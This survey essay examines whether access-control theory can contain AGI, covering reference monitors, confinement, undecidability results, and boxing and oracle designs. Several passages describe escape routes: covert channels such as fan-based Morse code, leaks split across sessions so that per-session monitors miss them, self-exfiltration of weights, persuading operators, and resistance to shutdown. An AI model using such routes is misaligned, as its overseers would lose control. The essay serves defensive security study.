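# Containing artificial general intelligence: what access-control standards can and cannot do about growing and unforeseen capabilities

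## What access control, access gating and containment each restrict

Access control is the part of computer security that sets rules about which user or program may perform which action on which resource. A computer system enforces these rules, which might specify which clerk may open the payroll file or which program may write to a disk. Engineers worked out the main ideas around 1970 for large machines that many people shared, and phones, cloud services and AI products now use the same ideas.

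Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people can. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm, sets a specific level: a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Administrators normally write permissions in advance, for programs whose behaviour somebody understands. But AI developers do not know everything a new model can do, users keep finding more abilities, and the next model will do things this one cannot. This raises the question of whether permission rules can contain a system whose abilities are not fixed.

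A company can restrict an AI system in at least three ways. Access gating limits which people or organisations may use the model. Access control limits which files, tools and services the system may use. Containment limits what the system can affect, whoever uses it and whatever it tries to do. A company can be strict about one of these and careless about another, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

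### Subjects, objects and rights

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) introduced the access matrix, the standard model of access control. The matrix is a table in which each row represents a subject, meaning anything that can act, such as a user or a running program. Each column represents an object, such as a file or a device, and each cell lists the rights that the row's subject has over the column's object. If A is the matrix, a request by subject s to perform action r on object o succeeds only when r appears in the cell A[s, o]. In Lampson's example, one subject owns a file, may read and write it, and has given two others the right to read it. If one of those two tries to write to the file, the system refuses because the cell does not contain that right.

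The matrix also includes rights to change the matrix itself. An object's owner can add rights to that object's column, and some rights carry a flag that lets the holder pass them on. One cell is therefore rarely enough to determine whether a user can reach an object. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of a user named O'Hara and a file X. To learn whether O'Hara can reach X, an auditor must check whether he has access, then whether he may change X's permissions, then whether he may change who may change them. Similarly, an AI system with the right to edit a configuration file can have much more power than its row in the matrix shows.

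Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should have only the privileges that the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs and users to investigate when something goes wrong. To apply the principle, somebody must know what the job requires, as somebody does for a payroll program. Shah and colleagues are hopeful about applying it to AI systems too, because these tend to do more specialised work than a human employee does. They suggest that a system that writes software might manage with read-only internet access and a short list of sites to which it may send data, restrictions no human engineer could work under. That seems right for narrow systems, but the argument gets weaker as one system takes over more of the engineer's job, which is the commercial purpose of building AGI.

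Rules also need something to enforce them. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances would share. The usual defence at the time was a barrier around the machine and all its users. Anderson's panel pointed out that the barrier does nothing about a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can write programs. The defence had to sit inside the machine, in a component that checks every reference by any program to any other program, file or device. The report called this the reference monitor and set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it:

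- It must be tamperproof, since a subject that can alter the check can remove it.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that runs without the check becomes part of the security machinery, and needs the same scrutiny.
- It must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it meets the other two requirements.

Few systems of the day came close to this standard. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended that check while running most of the operating system's code. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

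Anderson's requirements are still current. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) repeats them nearly word for word in its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), under the entry on reference monitors, which CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces. However, that entry is in none of the catalogue's low, moderate or high baselines, the standard packages from which an organisation starts, so an organisation can adopt the strictest package and have no reference monitor.

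Anderson's malicious user is a better model for a capable AI system than the outside hacker is. The system has legitimate access, it can write and run programs, and its overseers may be wrong about what it is trying to do. If the reference monitor works, it refuses any request whose cell in the access matrix is empty, however clever the subject is. But the monitor enforces whatever matrix people give it, even a bad one, and Anderson left several things outside its scope, including the identification of users, physical security and the correct working of the hardware.

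### Models, agents and sandboxes

A model is a trained neural network. Its weights are the numbers learned in training, often many billions of them, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download and run the model. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through an interface.

On its own, a model only produces output, such as text. An agent is a model with the means to act. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) borrow the programmer Simon Willison's definition that a language-model agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A surrounding program, the runtime, sends the model a request and descriptions of the available tools. The model's output names a tool and what to do with it. The runtime carries out the action, adds the result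 to the model's next input, and repeats the process until the task is complete or it reaches a step limit.

The runtime opens files on the model's behalf, which makes it an obvious place for a reference monitor. Pirch and colleagues recommend putting one there, treating the model as an untrusted user and the runtime as the kernel, the core of an operating system that stands between users and the hardware. In all four open-source agents they examined, however, the check on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text, so nothing protected the check from that text. Many of the agents' security rules were plain sentences in the model's instructions. These make good behaviour more likely but can't enforce it, and later text can override them.

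In computer security, a sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits the files, tools and networks a program can reach. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) observe in *AI Sandboxes* that AI researchers also use the word for simulators, virtual copies of physical equipment and supervised trials, which have different boundaries and support different conclusions. Only a sandbox in the security sense provides containment. A simulated warehouse, for example, may be an excellent place to test a robot's controller but have no security barrier.

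### What a system may do and what it can do

A permission is something a system is allowed to do, while a capability, as AI researchers use the word, is something a model can do given some input, some tools and some amount of effort. (In older security writing, "capability" can mean a kind of permission. Saltzer and Schroeder use it for an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to an object.) Administrators set permissions, whereas training produces capabilities, which people discover afterwards through testing and use.

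A fixed permission can let a system do more as the system's skill grows. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes a system whose only task is to get a high score at Super Mario Brothers and whose only permission, in effect, is to press the buttons. Human players have already found that button presses can trigger bugs in the game, some of which let the player run arbitrary code on the console. Babcock and colleagues then imagine a system that goes further, from the emulated console to the computer hosting it. That last step is speculation, but human players needed no permission beyond pressing buttons to run their own code.

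Elicitation means drawing capabilities out of a model through better prompts, added tools, more computation or further training. According to Shah and colleagues, the aim is to find what the model could do after as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. They cite work from 2024 in which researchers raised scores on a test of hacking-related skills by up to twenty times, partly by giving models tools and having them reason step by step. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and the best result anyone could have drawn out. Its size is hard to know because there is always some further way to improve the result, so a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Users, outsiders and the agent itself can also draw out abilities that the designers neither specified nor measured. Pirch and colleagues describe agents that install third-party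 "skills", which are written descriptions of how to accomplish new things, from marketplaces offering more than a million of them. Some agents can also modify their own code.

A capability trajectory is the course of such changes over time, for one system or for the whole field. Shah and colleagues assume that it is roughly continuous, meaning that general capabilities will not leap far ahead of gradual increases in computing power and research effort. That helps a developer who tests often, but progress could still be fast in calendar time, because AI systems that automate AI research could speed it up considerably. Shah and colleagues also concede that it is hard to say now which safeguards will suit capabilities far beyond the present frontier. This is one reason capability thresholds, the stated levels at which stronger safeguards become due, need regular revision.

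A barrier gets weaker as the system behind it becomes more capable, even if nobody changes the barrier. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss the "work factor", the work needed to defeat a mechanism compared with the attacker's resources. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible passwords of four letters. That may be enough to stop a person typing guesses, but a machine that tries a million a second can try them all in less than half a second. Most protection mechanisms can't be defeated by guessing, so an attacker has to search for a mistake in how they were built. Saltzer and Schroeder thought reliable estimates of the length of such a search very difficult to make. A system that keeps improving at finding software flaws shortens the search by an amount that nobody can state beforehand.

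### The three measures compared

| | Access gating | Access control on the agent | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps from what | People from a model or its weights | An agent from particular files, tools and services | A model's effects from the world outside a boundary |
| Whose conduct is the worry | A malicious user or a thief | An agent that errs or misbehaves, or an outsider who manipulates it | The model itself, and anyone or anything acting through it |
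| What someone must know in advance | Which capabilities are dangerous, and whom to trust | Which actions the task needs, and which of them do harm in combination | Every channel through which an effect can leave |
| What defeats it | Stolen or published weights, a trusted person with bad intentions, a dangerous capability that no test revealed | A harmful sequence of permitted actions, or a check that the agent can bypass | An overlooked channel, a flaw in the barrier, or a person who opens it |

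The left-hand column depends most on measurement, because a developer who has not discovered that a model is dangerous has no reason to restrict who uses it. Containment is meant to depend on measurement least. Babcock and colleagues define it as preventing an AGI from tampering with its environment without authorisation while keeping observations of it trustworthy during tests. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018) emphasises control over what passes in either direction between an AGI and people. Babcock and colleagues also require the container to hold even if the system inside proves significantly more intelligent than anyone anticipated, a requirement ordinary access control never had to meet. They consider least privilege a sound starting point but think no existing mechanism is adequate as it stands.

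Access control and containment can use the same mechanisms. A list of permitted websites, for example, is a form of access control and may also be part of a container. Access control checks requests one at a time and is meant to ensure that no forbidden request succeeds. Containment is meant to limit the total of what gets out, so it can fail even when every individual check succeeds.

Google DeepMind's approach similarly sorts its defences by whether the adversary is the user or the AI system. Shah and colleagues call it misuse when a user instructs the system to do harm, and misalignment when the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Against misuse they propose access restrictions, including a review of the customer's intended use, identity checks like those that banks perform, and continued monitoring for suspicious patterns. A developer might offer the general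 public a version of the model without some dangerous skill and keep the full version for vetted users. Against misalignment they propose security at the level of the whole system. The developer treats the AI as an "untrusted insider", gives it its own identity and permissions, logs what it does and runs it in a sandbox. Conventional sandboxes rely on a large body of trusted code, which invariably has flaws, and Shah and colleagues expected in 2025 that AI systems would eventually be able to escape them. The boundary failures at AI laboratories followed in 2026. They propose shrinking the trusted code to a narrow interface and proving mathematically that it does what it should, which is again Anderson's third requirement.

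Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some controls address both misuse and misalignment. The clearest example is the protection of weights, which they place under misuse because a thief who takes the weights can strip out the safeguards and ignore every restriction on customers. But a misaligned system that copied its own weights to an outside computer would also escape its sandbox and logging, and for that danger they refer back to much the same controls. They also mention a mixed case, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it get the weights out. Sandboxes, a control for misalignment, also help against misuse. If an outsider plants instructions in a web page that an agent reads, a sandbox limits the damage even though the model itself had no bad aim.

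The measures differ more in timing than in motive. Gating starts to matter when someone outside the development team wants to use the model. Before that, the developer's own authorized staff run it to find out what it can do. Babcock and colleagues note that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves." Gating can still protect the weights from theft at that stage, but if the model itself is the danger, only limits on what it can reach and affect offer any protection.

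### A coding agent that breaks no rule

Suppose that a retailer uses an agent to maintain its software. The agent may install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from a public registry, and it may read one database. Its row of the access matrix looks like this:

| | Customer database | Project folder | Package registry | Company e-mail | Payment system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | read | read, write | download, install | none | none |

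These permissions follow the principle of least privilege reasonably well, since the agent cannot alter customer records, send messages or move money. An engineer asks the agent to find out why a sales report takes so long to run. The agent reads several thousand customer records, saves them in the project folder as test data, and installs a package that measures the speed of database queries. The package's set-up program starts automatically and runs with the agent's rights. It copies the contents of the folder, including the customers' names and addresses, into a diagnostic file and sends the file to the package's publisher over the network connection that installation requires.

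A perfect reference monitor would have allowed every step, because the agent had the right to read the database, write to the folder and install the package. The set-up program ran with the agent's rights, and the connection was open because installation needs one. The log does not show whose fault the theft was. The publisher may have been careless or criminal, the engineer may have chosen the task with the theft in mind, or the model may have selected the package because of what it would do. The harm came from the order of the steps, because the matrix no longer controlled the records once the agent had read them. The system lacked control over information after its release, which Saltzer and Schroeder called "putting strings on information". They found that systems offering it were rare and incomplete. Stopping a program from leaking what it may legitimately read is Lampson's confinement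 problem.

Access gating would not have helped, because the engineer is an employee in good standing with an ordinary request and would pass any sensible vetting. It might have helped if the engineer had been the thief and the vetting had caught this.

Tighter access control could have stopped the leak. The retailer could have let the agent read a copy of the database without names and addresses, or allowed only packages that its own staff had checked. It could also have withdrawn the right to install anything once the agent had read customer data, though that rule needs a record of past actions, and the plain matrix lists only present rights. Each fix requires somebody to notice beforehand that reading and installing are dangerous together. That is easy with two permissions, but thirty permissions make 870 ordered pairs and 24,360 ordered sequences of three. Most are harmless, and no administrator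 will inspect them all. A more capable agent, or a more capable person directing one, will find more of the harmful ones and can use them to do harm while following every permission rule.

Containment could have stopped the leak without anyone foreseeing it. Suppose the agent works in a sandbox with no route to the outside, and the retailer keeps a copy of the package registry within the boundary. The set-up program would still run and gather its file, but its attempt to connect would fail. The same would happen with any other package, whatever the motive, because containment requires knowing the routes out but doesn't require predicting the plan.

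It is hard even to identify every channel out of a contained environment. Pirch and colleagues warn that controls on egress, the traffic leaving the environment, have to cover web browsing, e-mail, messaging and shell commands, since an attacker who finds one channel closed will choose another. People are a channel too, and Babcock and colleagues think a sufficiently clever system might persuade an operator to let it out. The repaired software eventually has to leave even the retailer's sealed sandbox, and customer records could leave with it as test data unless a reviewer notices them. If the engineer had asked the agent to publish the report on the company's website, the sandbox would have needed an outgoing channel from the start, and someone would have had to decide what could pass through it.

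## Proofs about the limits of enforced boundaries

Computer scientists have been proving theorems about enforced boundaries since the 1970s. The theorems are valid, but most of them rule out something narrower than containment. Some writers on AI nevertheless cite such theorems as proof that nobody can contain a superintelligent system.

### Leaks through channels nobody meant to provide

The package in the retailer's sandbox is a case of the confinement problem. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a hypothetical customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote. The customer knows how to stop the program from reading anything else, but not how to stop it from passing the data to its owner. A leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike a faulty calculation, which at least produces wrong answers.

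Lampson sorted the ways a program can leak data into storage, legitimate and covert channels. Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program needs to produce, such as the bill for its services, whose amount can encode some of the data. Covert channels were never intended for communication. For example, a program can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can detect the pattern from the machine's performance. Noise slows the leak but doesn't stop it, because a suitable code can transmit the message reliably as long as the effect on performance is not zero.

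Even storage can be hard to recognise. Some systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. On such a system, a confined program with permission only to read the file can signal a one by holding it open and a zero by closing it. The owner's program receives the bit by trying to open the file for writing.

Lampson gave an informal argument about these channels, not a theorem. Total isolation is enough to confine a program if the program also keeps no memory between uses. But total isolation is impractical, because even innocent requests to the operating system can carry signals. Lampson therefore allowed a confined program to call trusted programs, and required any untrusted program it calls to be confined too. The trusted operating system must then block every channel, and he doubted that anyone could rigorously list them all in a system of even moderate complexity.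 *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes covert channels as typically side effects of trusted software working properly. A reference monitor can therefore meet all three of Anderson's requirements and still leave covert channels open.

Lampson nevertheless thought confinement was possible. He proposed that the customer determine what goes into every legitimate and covert channel, and that the operating system enforce this. The customer can work out the bill from a published price list. The operating system can slow the program down or add pointless disk accesses until its effect on the machine matches the customer's specification. This may be inefficient, so Lampson also suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

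Whether a limit on leakage is good enough depends on the size of the secret. A limit of one bit per second protects a model's weights very well but is nearly worthless for protecting a password. At that rate, a leak carries 86,400 bits (10,800 bytes) a day, or about 1,800 words of plain English text. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in four minutes and 16 seconds, while a model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each would take about 50,000 years.

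Lampson's rules fit AI agents badly in two ways. Many agents keep notes between tasks, so they are not memoryless. And the customer can control the bill only because they can calculate it, whereas people ask an AI system questions because they can't work out the answers themselves. The answer is a legitimate channel that may hold thousands of bits. It can be worded in many acceptable ways, and a reader can't reliably tell whether the choice of wording carries a message.

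### Whether a permission can ever spread

To find out whether O'Hara could reach file X, Saltzer and Schroeder's auditor had to trace a chain of rights that let their holders change other rights. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether an algorithm could do such an audit for every system. They modelled a system as an access matrix with a list of commands. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, performs a fixed sequence of operations, which can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. A right leaks when a command puts it into a cell that did not contain it. Many such leaks are harmless, as when an owner shares a file, so the auditor removes the trusted subjects from the matrix before asking whether the others could ever make the right leak.

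Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system in finite time. They relied on Alan Turing's 1936 result about the halting problem, which showed that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on itself and then does the opposite of the result.

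The proof turns the access matrix into a computer. A Turing machine is a simple model computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time, by rules that depend on the machine's current state. Harrison and colleagues represented each cell of the tape by a subject, and made each subject the owner of the next one to keep them in order. A symbol on the tape becomes a right that the subject holds over itself, and so does the machine's state at the place where the head is. If the tape reads W X Y Z, the head is on the second cell and the machine is in state q, the matrix is:

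| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | W | own | | |
| s2 | | X, q | own | |
| s3 | | | Y | own |
| s4 | | | | Z, end |

Suppose a machine that reads X in state q must write Y, move left and enter state p. The matching command checks that s1 owns s2 and that s2 holds X and q. It deletes those two rights, gives Y to s2 and gives p to s1. When the head moves past the end of the tape, a command creates a new subject. Every step of any computation becomes a permitted change to the matrix, and the right representing the machine's final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could determine whether a right can leak in any given system could therefore solve a problem that Turing proved unsolvable.

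The undecidability in this proof comes entirely from the rules for creating subjects and passing on rights; none of the subjects is intelligent. A platform that lets AI agents start other agents and delegate permissions to them has both kinds of rules, though whether its audit is undecidable depends on the exact rules.

The question becomes decidable if each command performs only one operation. In Harrison and colleagues' proof, the shortest possible leak then has a bounded length, so an algorithm can try every sequence of commands up to that length. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a mistake in this proof. It ignored commands that delete rights, although deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak under the 1976 definition. They repaired the proof and confirmed that the general problem is also undecidable under a more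 natural definition, which asks whether a right can appear in a cell where it was absent at the start.

Allowing only one operation per command is a severe restriction, because creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two. Forbidding the creation of subjects and objects also makes the question decidable, but computing the answer may take far too long. A matrix with 10 rows, 50 columns and 4 kinds of right has 2,000 yes-or-no entries, so it has 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a 603-digit number. An algorithm does not always have to check every state, but Harrison and colleagues thought the worst cases probably require exponential time.

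Harrison and colleagues also explained, by analogy with programming languages, why their theorem should not discourage people who verify operating systems. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but language designers have a conservative test. Any grammar that passes is unambiguous, though one that fails may be too, and most programming languages have grammars that pass. Harrison and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to find an equally useful test for permissions. But in the same year, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. A designer who wants an auditable system can therefore choose sharing rules that make such an algorithm possible.

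Even a favourable audit would cover only how rights spread. The retailer's customer records left the company though no cell of the matrix changed.

### What a monitor can learn from one run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a reference monitor could possibly enforce. His analysis covers firewalls and operating-system kernels as well, but not tools that analyse or rewrite a program before it runs. He found three conditions, all of which follow from what the monitor cannot see:

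- The policy has to judge each execution on its own, because the monitor has no access to other possible executions. There must be a test p such that a system satisfies the policy exactly when p(σ) is true for every execution σ.
- If the beginning of an execution fails the test, every continuation of it must fail too. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a bad beginning in the hope of a good ending.
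- An execution that fails must fail after a finite number of steps. Otherwise the monitor never has a moment at which to act.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, which are rules under which some definite bad thing never happens. Access control is a safety property because it forbids any operation without the necessary right. A guarantee that every user will eventually get access to a printer is not one, because a user who is still waiting could still get access later.

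Rules that depend on past actions can also be safety properties. One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor needs only two states, one for before the first read and one for after. The rule works only if the designers have identified every way of sending a message, and Schneider warned that some of these may lie deep inside the system. Lampson had the same difficulty with listing channels.

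Schneider also assumes that the monitor can stop any event it needs to, but some events are beyond any monitor's control. For example, a monitor cannot enforce a limit on how many seconds a user waits by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues separated the actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe, and gave exact conditions for enforcement in this setting.

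Rules about information flow fail Schneider's first condition. If a program prints a 1 and a secret bit is also 1, whether the program leaked the secret depends on what it could have printed if the secret had been 0, and the monitor never observes that execution. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a policy on the whole set of a system's possible executions. One of its examples is a program that may print 0, 1 or the secret bit, with no fixed rule for choosing. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that they should not depend on the secret. If the program is then restricted to always printing the secret bit, it violates the policy, even though every remaining execution was permitted before. By contrast, ruling out executions never makes a system violate a safety property.

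Another of their examples is a secret split into several shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. The policy is that the system must not output all the shares over its executions taken together. A run that outputs only one share can look harmless, so an operator who checks an agent's sessions separately could miss the leak. Treating all the sessions as one long execution would help, but only if the monitor could recognise the shares.

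One way around Schneider's limit is to have a monitor enforce a stricter rule that implies the one people want, such as a ban on all messages after the system reads a secret. This blocks harmless messages too, and the strictest version blocks everything. Another way is to analyse the system instead of watching it run. Clarkson and Schneider proved that if some fixed number of executions is always enough to expose a violation, a verifier can combine that many copies of the system and check an ordinary safety property of the combination. *A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) presents a logic for policies that compare several executions, and a prototype checker for part of that logic. But such a checker needs a model of all the possible executions, which is very hard to supply for a neural network with billions of weights.

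Capabilities in the AI sense raise a similar problem, although these papers do not discuss them. A model that does X in one execution can do X, but a model that fails to do X might have done it with a different input. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a policy that requires at least one possible execution to terminate. No finite set of unfinished executions can show that a system violates this policy, because another execution might terminate. Similarly, no finite set of failures can prove that a model lacks a capability if the possible inputs are unlimited.

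Real models accept inputs of limited length, but there are still far too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 fragments. Random testing provides some evidence. If X never occurs in 3,000 random trials, a tester can be 95% confident that it occurs less than about once in 1,000 prompts drawn the same way. However, this estimate doesn't apply to someone who is deliberately searching for a prompt that causes X.

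A monitor can still block X if X is a listed action that it can detect. For example, it can block every payment without anyone knowing what the model would have bought. But monitoring is not enough for a rule that requires stronger safeguards once a model can do X, because watching ordinary use cannot establish that the model is still unable to do X.

### The halting-problem argument against containment

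Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied Turing's theorem directly to AI. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a version of their paper in 2021. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives an input D, potentially as complex as the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. They call the machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict that running R on D will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. Their proof that no such strategy exists goes as follows:

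1. Suppose that there is an algorithm, Harm, that always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation from the world and then performs a harmful action.
3. HaltHarm does harm if T halts on I. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful action.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T halts on I. No algorithm can do this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

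Alfonseca and colleagues apply this theorem to superintelligence by assuming that the machine can simulate any program, that its input can include any program's input, and that its language contains at least one explicitly harmful operation. Their reduction is correct and proves that no general algorithm can predict harm perfectly. Whether this makes containment impossible depends on what containment requires.

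One objection is that a question can be undecidable in general and still be answerable for a particular system. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, makes this point about Rice's theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues also use. By that theorem, no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute.

An example in Alfonseca and colleagues' paper has since become evidence for this objection. To convey how hard containment would be, they discuss busy beavers, which are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. In 2016 nobody knew whether about 40 programs with five internal states would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. However, no algorithm can find the busy beavers of every size.

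Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a superintelligence would not be so restricted. They are partly right, because if one fixed program will run any code it receives, no algorithm can predict its behaviour on every input. Harrison and colleagues likewise found that a single permission system can be complex enough that auditing it is undecidable. But developers can design a system with limited running time and memory, and a machine that can simulate any program will not necessarily run whatever program it is given and then do harm.

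Fox also argues that Rice's theorem does not apply to containment, because containment depends on how a machine computes as well as on its output. A program might write a secret in its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer, and anyone watching the memory would learn the secret. Fox concludes that the decidability of containment remains open, though he accepts that the problem is undecidable on Alfonseca and colleagues' definition and suspects that it is undecidable on his own. The halting argument probably shows that it is, because a program that runs T without revealing anything secret and then prints a secret is contained, even in Fox's sense, only if T never halts.

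A second objection concerns the word "otherwise" in the definition of containment, which requires the controller to allow every harmless program as well as stop every harmful one. If it only had to stop harmful programs, the controller could refuse any program that nobody has proved safe. It would refuse HaltHarm unless it had a proof that T never halts, and it would never let a harmful program through. Proof-carrying code, which Schneider describes, is a practical example. The program arrives with a proof that it obeys the security policy, and a computer checks the proof before running the program.

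Such a controller also refuses harmless and useful programs, perhaps nearly all of them. Alfonseca and colleagues believe that problems such as epidemics and poverty require systems too general for available verification methods. They may be right, but the halting problem doesn't settle how useful a provably safe system could be.

The strongest objection to the argument is that people can block an effect without predicting it. HaltHarm, for example, runs T in isolation and then attempts a harmful operation. A reference monitor that forbids the operation will stop HaltHarm if it gets that far, and nobody has to predict whether it will. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) uses this idea in a machine-checked proof that covers every action an AI system could request through a defined boundary.

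This works for harmful effects that somebody can list. Prediction becomes necessary again when the permitted output is advice and following it would cause the harm. A reviewer must then judge the advice, as the retailer's reviewer must judge repaired software before it leaves the sandbox. Such judgements may be very difficult, mainly because of what the reviewer doesn't know about the world.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs with practical confidence, but no absolute guarantee, that these will not cause a catastrophe. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because it is harder to make assumptions about systems that learn and adapt. That worry is reasonable, but it does not depend on the halting problem being unsolvable.

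### Haider's five limits

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* argues that complete control of AGI and superintelligence is impossible. She defines complete control as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. She combines the halting argument with four others, giving five limits: incompleteness, indeterminacy, incorrigibility, unverifiability and incomputability. Her main concern is systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

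Haider's argument from incomputability is the same as Alfonseca and colleagues', and the same objections apply. Her argument from incompleteness adds nothing to it. She starts from Gödel's theorem that any sufficiently powerful formal system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove, and compares these statements with the order "Disobey this order", which no AI can consistently obey. But an operator can avoid giving contradictory orders, and a blocked network connection does not rely on orders at all.

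Haider uses "indeterminacy" to mean that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a complete set of rules. Her example is a self-driving car that must endanger either pedestrians or its passengers. Indeterminacy strengthens the case against a controller that predicts harm, because Alfonseca and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that people could specify harm precisely. It is a much weaker objection to a rule that no data may leave a network, because that rule requires no moral judgement from the machine.

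Incorrigibility is an AI system's resistance to correction or shutdown. Haider cites theoretical work by Soares and colleagues on agents designed to be indifferent to being shut down. Such an agent might let its successors lose their off switch if preserving it were even slightly disadvantageous. This is a reason to build an off switch that works without the system's cooperation, and to expect that a system might look for gaps in a boundary, though it doesn't prove that a boundary must fail.

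The unverifiability argument matters most for systems whose abilities grow. It relies on Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness. Haider imagines an AI that takes only actions it can prove to have good consequences, and that must design a more powerful successor. To approve the successor, it would have to trust reasoning at least as strong as its own, which it cannot prove sound. This is an obstacle to a chain of self-improving systems in which each version certifies the next, and it is not part of the halting argument. However, it doesn't stop people from verifying a fixed boundary around every version. The strength of a formal system is also different from intelligence, since a small program can check a proof that only a far more capable system could have found.

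Haider concludes that developers should stop pursuing complete control and put their resources into monitoring, human oversight and other ways of managing risk. That advice is sensible for complete control, which she defines to include predicting everything the system will do. But developers can still try to prove something narrower, such as that a system can send data only through one connection that they check.

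## Designs for containing a highly capable system

A container has to let some output through, or there is no reason to run the system inside it. Proposals differ in what output they allow and in how far they trust the people who receive it. Researchers developed most of these designs in the 2010s, when no AI system was capable enough to need containment, so many of them assume a hypothetical superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person.

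### Systems that only answer questions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examine an oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. Someone types a question, the system displays an answer on a screen, and people decide what to do about it. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, list precautions developers could add, such as physical isolation, periodic resets of the system's memory, and a virtual world around the system where any unfriendly intentions would show first. The resets have the same purpose as Lampson's rule that a confined program keep no memory between uses. A system that forgets each conversation cannot as easily spread a plan over many of them.

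*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes oracles, which only answer questions, as not particularly safe but still "strictly safer" than general AIs. People remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering, and may come to depend on the oracle. The comparison is right about the system's options, because the same system with a network connection could still do anything the oracle can do with words. It is less clearly right about the total risk, because a developer might build a system that would otherwise seem too dangerous if it only answers questions, and people might follow its answers more readily for the same reason.

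Any answer that people act on is an output channel. Suppose researchers ask an oracle for a drug to treat some disease. Chemists make the compound and doctors give it to patients, carrying out the steps that the oracle can't. If they understand the drug well enough to check it, the oracle has saved them time at little risk. Otherwise, isolating the computer does not protect the patients.

Developers can limit how much information a system can send out, for example by allowing only yes-or-no answers. Twenty such answers can distinguish only 2²⁰ possibilities, about a million. This limits leaks, but even a one-bit answer could cause serious harm if it is a wrong answer to a question like "Is this reactor design safe?"

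*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) proposed a protocol that also restricts the questions. People ask only "safe questions", which they could have answered themselves with more resources, and the system chooses from a short list of answers. For example, scientists might list five lines of research and ask which is most likely to succeed. Only unintelligent programs supervise and maintain the system, and they have no option to release it.

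This protocol is designed for a system that may be both superintelligent and hostile, and it limits the damage quite well, because the most harm the system can do through its answer is to pick the worst of five projects that the scientists were already willing to try. But an unintelligent program can have bugs, and the protocol does nothing by itself about covert channels. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy gives the example of a system that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. He thinks that secure long-term confinement is unlikely and hopes that the protocol will give researchers a little more time.

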